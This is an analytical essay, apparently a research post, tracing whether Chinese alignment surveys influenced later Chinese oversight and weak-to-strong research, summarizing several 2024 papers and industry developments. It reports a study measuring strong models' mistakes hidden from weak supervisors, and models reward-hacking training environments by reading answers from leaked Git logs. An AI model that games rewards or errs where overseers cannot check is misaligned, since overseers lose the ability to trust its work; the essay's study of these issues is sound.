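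The most ambitious oversight paper by members of the Academy group gives little evidence that the group was following its own survey. When it introduces scalable oversight, it cites the Peking University survey but not the Academy survey, which two of its authors had helped write. A note credits the main idea to a discussion between Jie Lou and Xing Yu, who both worked at Xiaohongshu and did not work on the Academy survey.

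Lou is also second author on *Critic-CoT*, and both papers' lead authors did the work as interns at Xiaohongshu. The overlap in authors is therefore evidence of Xiaohongshu's influence at least as much as the survey's. The company may have wanted better critics for its own models, or Lou may have found the problem interesting.

Xinyu Lu's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, also lists a paper on getting models to follow rules in order of priority and another on using feedback about a model's knowledge to reduce false statements. Judging by their titles, both belong to the search for automatic training signals, and neither has much to do with helping people judge work that is too hard for them.

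## Whether other Chinese researchers followed the surveys

The surveys' authors may have planned their later projects before writing the surveys, so later work by researchers who had no part in either survey is a better test of influence.

### What influence would look like

The clearest evidence would be a paper that cites one of the surveys as its reason for choosing a problem. Distinctive vocabulary would also be evidence, since a team that sorts its aims under RICE, or divides its work into forward and backward alignment, has probably read the Peking University survey or something based on it. So would a laboratory's switch to a new line of work soon after a survey appeared, if it had no other obvious reason.

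Sharing a topic with the Peking University survey is weak evidence that a paper was influenced by it, because the survey covers nearly every topic in AI safety. Suppose that 95% of the papers it influenced discuss a topic it covers, but so do 90% of safety papers by people who never read it. Someone who began with a 50% estimate of influence should raise it only to 51% after finding a shared topic. An explicit statement that the survey prompted the project is much stronger evidence. If 20% of influenced papers contain such a statement and only 1% of the others do, finding one should raise the estimate from 50% to about 95%. Not finding one should lower it only to about 45%, since most influenced researchers would never say so. These percentages are invented, but with the real ones, finding a statement would probably still change the estimate much more than not finding one.

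Shared vocabulary can also mislead, because three of the four RICE objectives were familiar ideas in China before the survey. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun of Peking University and six others. They traced the risks of very advanced AI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a loss of control, which correspond closely to interpretability, robustness and controllability. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua University, has criticized current AI on similar grounds. A Chinese paper that lists these three aims may therefore owe nothing to the survey, though use of the acronym would be stronger evidence of influence.

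### Helping people repair programs

A Tsinghua group ran the kind of experiment with human supervisors that the Peking University survey's chapter on oversight seems to call for. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Jiaxin Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 30 programmers faulty contest programs written by GPT-4. (Jiaxin Wen is not the Xueru Wen who led the work on recursive critique.) Eleven of the programmers were experts, including six medalists from national or international olympiads, and the study took 177 hours of participants' time.

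The idea was to split each faulty program into smaller functions, so that people could find the fault more easily. But some ways of splitting a program help more than others, so the researchers needed a measure of helpfulness:

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(t) dt

Here eval(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after a person has worked on it for time t. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at first, and someone has an hour to fix it. If she repairs it completely after 20 minutes, η is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 48. If she needs 50 minutes, η is 30. Faster repairs and better repairs both raise η.

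The method works like this:

1. Split some faulty programs in several ways, have people repair them, and record η along with their comments on what helped.
2. Show a language model a few of these comparisons.
3. Have the model criticise a new way of splitting a program, rewrite it, and rank the candidates.
4. Check that the split program still gives the same outputs as the original on the tests, so that any improvement comes from the person's repairs.

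Non-experts fully repaired about 19 of the 30 test programs with this help, compared with 9 without it. Experts repaired 27 with it and 17 without it. The help also cut the time non-experts took to get programs to pass 68% of their tests from 40 minutes to 12.

When people compared two ways of splitting a program and judged which would help more, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time after seeing examples of real repairs. This is a problem for RLHF, which relies on people's stated preferences, and it supports measuring what people can do with an AI's help instead of asking whether they like it.

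The programmers had two advantages that an overseer often lacks. Every program they received was faulty, and tests could show whether a repair had worked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

### Learning from a weak teacher's mistakes

Most of the other related work concerns weak-to-strong generalization. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), working in Shanghai, tested whether it works for mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. Their student was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and their teachers were three much smaller models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a student trained to copy all the solutions of the smallest teacher, Gemma 2B, got 10.0% right, less than the teacher's own 11.6%.

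They therefore tried to copy the teacher more selectively:

1. The teacher solves each problem. The student solves it too, after seeing four of the teacher's solutions as examples.
2. If the two final answers agree, keep the solutions and train the student on them.
3. Have the trained student solve each problem ten times. If at least six attempts agree, treat their answer as correct.
4. Pair a solution that reaches this answer with one that doesn't, and train the student to prefer the first. One solution in each pair comes from the teacher.

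In one problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The teacher's solution left out the doubling and gave 15. The student's attempts mostly gave 25, so it learned to prefer its own solution to the teacher's.

On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, Gemma 2B scored 25.2%. A student that copied everything scored 29.0%, and one trained with the full method scored 64.5%. But much of that gain needed no training, because the student could already solve most of these problems once it saw what kind of answer to give. The untrained student scored 56.5% when shown four of the teacher's solutions, and 64.1% when the examples were better chosen.

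The method also depends on the teacher and student usually being right when they agree. On GSM8K, about 88% of the answers that Gemma 2B and the student agreed on were right, but on MATH, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 teacher, only 46% were. The last two steps raised accuracy on MATH by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 of the 500 test problems. With a different training algorithm, they lowered accuracy for every teacher. The method worked somewhat better with a newer pair of Llama models on a much harder set of olympiad questions, where the student got 49 of 313 right, compared with 39 after plain copying and 37 for the teacher alone.

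### Mistakes the supervisor can't see

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), at Renmin University and Tencent's WeChat, looked at the risks of the same arrangement in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They trained strong models to prefer harmless answers, using labels from a weaker model, and then added a competing objective. In one version they directly rewarded the strong model when it leaned towards a harmful answer, and in another they also trained it on 4,000 examples of helpful answers. The competing objective made the strong model get some cases wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

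The researchers wanted to know where those new mistakes fell:

Deception score = new mistakes on cases that only the strong model knows / all new mistakes

They count a model as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. If the competing objective causes 200 new mistakes and 80 of them are on cases the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't, the score is 0.4. A weak supervisor would have little chance of noticing those 80.

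In the tests with reward models, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the weak model was the smallest version of GPT-2. The scores rose as the gap in ability between the weak and strong models grew. They fell somewhat when the weak model trained a medium-sized model, which then trained the strong one. Using only the weak model's correct and confident labels did not help.

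"Deception" is a stronger term than the score supports. A weak teacher tends to give uncertain labels to cases it doesn't know, perhaps 0.6 where it would otherwise give 0.95. A small push from another objective can then move the student's prediction below 0.5, even if the student isn't trying to hide anything. The Renmin team checked whether the score rises merely because stronger models know more, and found that it rose faster than the share of cases only the strong model knew. That makes the simplest explanation less likely but doesn't rule out the effect of uncertain labels. The pattern also persisted when the teacher gave only a choice without a probability, though its choices would still have been least reliable on the cases it didn't know.

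Whatever the cause, the result is a problem for a human supervisor. If the proof-checker in the earlier examples can't follow anything after page three, a competing goal such as pleasing the reader may do most of its damage in the pages after that.

### Saving computation under the same name

Some papers use the phrase "weak-to-strong" for methods whose main attraction is that they are cheap. At the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, steered a large model without training it. They took two versions of a small model, one before and one after alignment training, and scored each piece of text y that the large model proposed in reply to a prompt x:

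score = log π_tuned(y | x) − log π_untuned(y | x)

Suppose the tuned version gives one continuation a probability of 0.02 and the untuned version gives it 0.01. Its score is log 2, or about 0.69. Another continuation gets 0.03 from the tuned version and 0.06 from the untuned one, so its score is about −0.69. The search keeps the first because alignment training doubled its probability and halved the second's, even though the second is still more likely under the tuned version. The large model then generates several continuations of the text kept so far, and the process repeats.

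On a test of following instructions, the method raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%. The small models' own win rates were only about 10%. Zhou and colleagues describe the method as both an instance of weak-to-strong generalization and a way to avoid the expense of training a large model.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, have even less to do with oversight. They take a model's weights before and after preference training, θ₀ and θ₁, and continue in the same direction:

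θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

If preference training moved a weight from 1.0 to 1.2 and α is 0.5, extrapolation moves it to 1.3. Extrapolation improved all 12 open models tested, by up to 4.5 percentage points on a similar test that corrects for length. A model trained on a fifth of the preference data reached 21.3% after extrapolation, compared with 17.3% for one trained on all the data without extrapolation. The method can also exaggerate unwanted behavior, such as a tendency to write long answers because annotators seemed to like them.

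In this paper, "weak" and "strong" describe the models before and after the calculation, and no weak model supervises a strong one. The authors later dropped "weak-to-strong" from the title, but anyone who had searched titles for the phrase before then would have counted the paper as research on the problem OpenAI had posed.

### What the papers cite

The table compares the reference lists of five papers, including Huang and colleagues' position paper on superalignment. It leaves out the Shanghai search method.

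| Paper | Where the authors worked | First posted | Peking University survey | Academy survey | Named starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, extrapolation | Tsinghua and two US universities | April 2024 | Not cited | Not yet published | Earlier work on averaging models' weights |
| Wen and colleagues, program repair | Tsinghua and UC Berkeley | June 2024 | Not cited | Not cited, but too recent to have mattered | Amodei and colleagues (2016); Christiano and colleagues (2018) |
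| Yang and colleagues, deception | Renmin and Tencent | June 2024, later revised | Cited once, for the word "alignment" | Not cited | Burns and colleagues |
| Yang and colleagues, reasoning | Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2024 | Not cited | Not cited | Burns and colleagues |
| Huang and colleagues, position paper | Tsinghua and one other Chinese university | December 2024 | Not cited | Not cited | OpenAI's work on superalignment and weak-to-strong generalization |

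None of the five papers gives either survey as a reason for its choice of problem. The only citation of either survey is in the Renmin paper, where it supports a sentence saying that researchers call this kind of training "alignment". The Renmin paper explains its concern about deception by referring to science fiction films such as *The Matrix*, which it discusses at more length than the survey.

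The position paper is the most informative case because it sets out a research agenda and appeared 14 months after the Peking University survey and six months after the Academy survey. It cites only one of the Chinese alignment surveys, Tianjin University's, and only to support the statement that unaligned models could be dangerous.

These groups did know the survey authors' other research. The Renmin paper cites Safe RLHF, the Peking University group's method for balancing helpfulness and harm. The Shanghai paper on reasoning cites a study of training data that Keming Lu, a co-author of the Academy survey, helped write. Huang and colleagues cite one method that Yaodong Yang worked on and another that Bowen Yu worked on. Yang and Yu each co-wrote one of the surveys, but Huang and colleagues cite neither survey. In this small sample, other researchers found the survey authors' experiments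 more useful than their surveys.

Five papers are too few to show whether other Chinese researchers followed the surveys, and they aren't fully independent, since Minlie Huang is an author of three. All five date from 2024, so a student would have had little time to read a survey, especially the Academy's, then choose a topic and finish a project. They are also all in English, and researchers who publish mainly in Chinese may have relied more on a survey with a Chinese version. A better test would be to draw papers from 2025 and 2026 at random, perhaps from Concordia AI's database of Chinese safety research, and ask their authors how they chose their topics.

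### Other reasons to choose the same problems

The work of Burns and colleagues at OpenAI is the strongest rival explanation for the weak-to-strong papers. If it prompted them, they should have begun to appear in early 2024 and copied its experimental design, without a similar rise in work on amplification, recursive reward modeling or debate. If researchers followed the Peking University survey, their interest should have spread more evenly across its five oversight frameworks, which did not include weak-to-strong generalization.

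The evidence points more to OpenAI's paper than to the surveys. By February 2024, two months after OpenAI's paper appeared and four months before the Academy survey, Jitao Sang and others had posted a paper with both "weak-to-strong generalization" and "scalable oversight" in its title. The Shanghai and Renmin teams both say they follow the set-up of Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. The Shanghai team also reports its results between a "weak floor" and a "strong ceiling", much as Burns and colleagues did.

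Personal contacts could explain the Tsinghua papers, since researchers with collaborators in the English-speaking field didn't need a survey to follow its work. Ruiqi Zhong of UC Berkeley is second author of the study of program repair, and Chujie Zheng did the extrapolation work while visiting UCLA. By September 2024, Jiaxin Wen and Minlie Huang had also worked with Samuel Bowman, who had helped redefine scalable oversight, on a paper about how RLHF can teach models to mislead people.

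Another possible cause is the success of rewards that a computer can calculate, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. If R1 changed researchers' priorities, they should have moved suddenly towards mathematics and code in early 2025, even in groups with no interest in oversight. The Academy survey also recommended learning from this kind of feedback, but its influence should have begun in mid-2024 and extended to its less fashionable suggestions, such as social simulation and principles written by the public.

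Some later work looks as we would expect if R1 had influenced it. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (May 2025), a weak model writes out long chains of reasoning and a stronger model learns to imitate them. The experiments compare versions of the method by whether the weak model's final answers are correct. Logogram describes a similar change at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose SafeWork-R1 project trains a model first on chains of reasoning and then with verifiable rewards. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, describes this as making "safe AI" rather than making AI safe afterwards, though Logogram sees no obvious fundamental difference from the usual way of training a leading model. Two examples don't establish a trend, and the five papers from 2024 are too early to test for one.

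Researchers with limited computing power would favour methods that avoid training large models. Following the Academy survey would often lead them the other way, because many of its methods replace human work with computation. Scarce hardware therefore explains the two methods that save computation better than the survey does. Zheng and colleagues at Tsinghua note that preference training for a 7-billion-parameter model commonly takes four or eight expensive graphics processors, whereas their method needs only one smaller processor. But academics everywhere are short of hardware, so the problem may not be specific to China.

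China's national content rules would encourage a different kind of research. Since August 2023, they have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid several kinds of prohibited content. A company responding to them would want tests of politically sensitive answers in Chinese, better filters and more reliable refusals. It would have little reason to study how people can supervise mathematics they don't understand. Nothing in the oversight papers looks like a response to the rules. Even the Renmin study, the only one about harmful content, uses English-language data from Anthropic. But the rules might draw researchers away from oversight altogether, and a sample of oversight papers would miss most of that effect.

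### A competing framework from Shanghai

Chinese researchers who wanted a domestic framework also had an alternative to both surveys. Logogram describes Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. The paper that proposes the law also sorts safety techniques into three layers, loosely based on computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest layer makes a system roughly aligned, the middle layer lets people intervene in how it works, and the highest has the system reflect on its own actions and values.

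The framework also includes scalable oversight, which the essay points out is more a research goal than a technique anyone can apply. The essay also questions where the framework places some methods. For example, the framework puts methods for making a model forget harmful knowledge in the lowest layer and RLHF in the middle one, although both often work by further training.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of China's most active centres of safety research and can support its own framework with staff and money. Neither survey had such backing. A Chinese paper from 2025 or later that uses the term "scalable oversight" may therefore have taken it from the laboratory's framework rather than from either survey.

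### Courses and companies

A survey can also influence people who never write papers. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) describe a Chinese AI safety community they founded, and say that the students on its courses often work at AI laboratories. CMLKevin and Sun also hope to help draft national and international safety standards. Their post mentions neither survey, but if a course like this assigned one, the survey's ideas could reach a company without being cited. They also want to work on "automated alignment", but don't explain in which sense.

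In October 2026, ByteDance's AI laboratory, Seed, decided to set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yan Lin will lead it and report to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), which relies on an internal email reported by the Chinese news outlet The Paper. The existing Responsible AI team will move there, along with some people who work on chat. The Paper called the department the first of its kind at a leading Chinese AI laboratory, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026).

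ByteDance's department will write specifications for how models should behave, train models to follow them, test the results and then monitor for risks. Almost any competent safety department would do these things, so their resemblance to the Peking University survey's alignment cycle is weak evidence of the survey's influence. The word "preparedness" in the department's name is a better clue, since OpenAI also uses it for its work on catastrophic risks. The department will cover some of the same dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. It will also try to keep AI agents within the limits that people have authorized, a practical concern for any company that sells them.

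Staffing may limit Chinese AI companies' alignment work more than a lack of ideas does. In November 2026, CMLKevin and Sun estimated that the main companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. They were seeking support for a project to place extra safety staff inside these companies, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage. The reports on ByteDance don't give the planned size of its new department.

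CMLKevin and Sun also report, from conversations with employees, that project leaders want senior researchers to work on making models more capable, and that people widely regard slowing development as too costly. Their own project concerns a more immediate problem than superhuman systems. Chinese laboratories buy training tasks from outside suppliers, and a model can often score well on a badly made task without doing the work. They say that two thirds of the training environments that the phone maker Xiaomi released with one of its models leaked information through Git logs, which record past changes to a program. A model may find the answer in these logs instead of working it out.

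The Academy survey recommended environments as a source of automatic feedback, but someone still has to check that the feedback is sound. By the November estimate, a leading company's entire alignment staff would be at most a third as many people as the programmers in the Tsinghua study.
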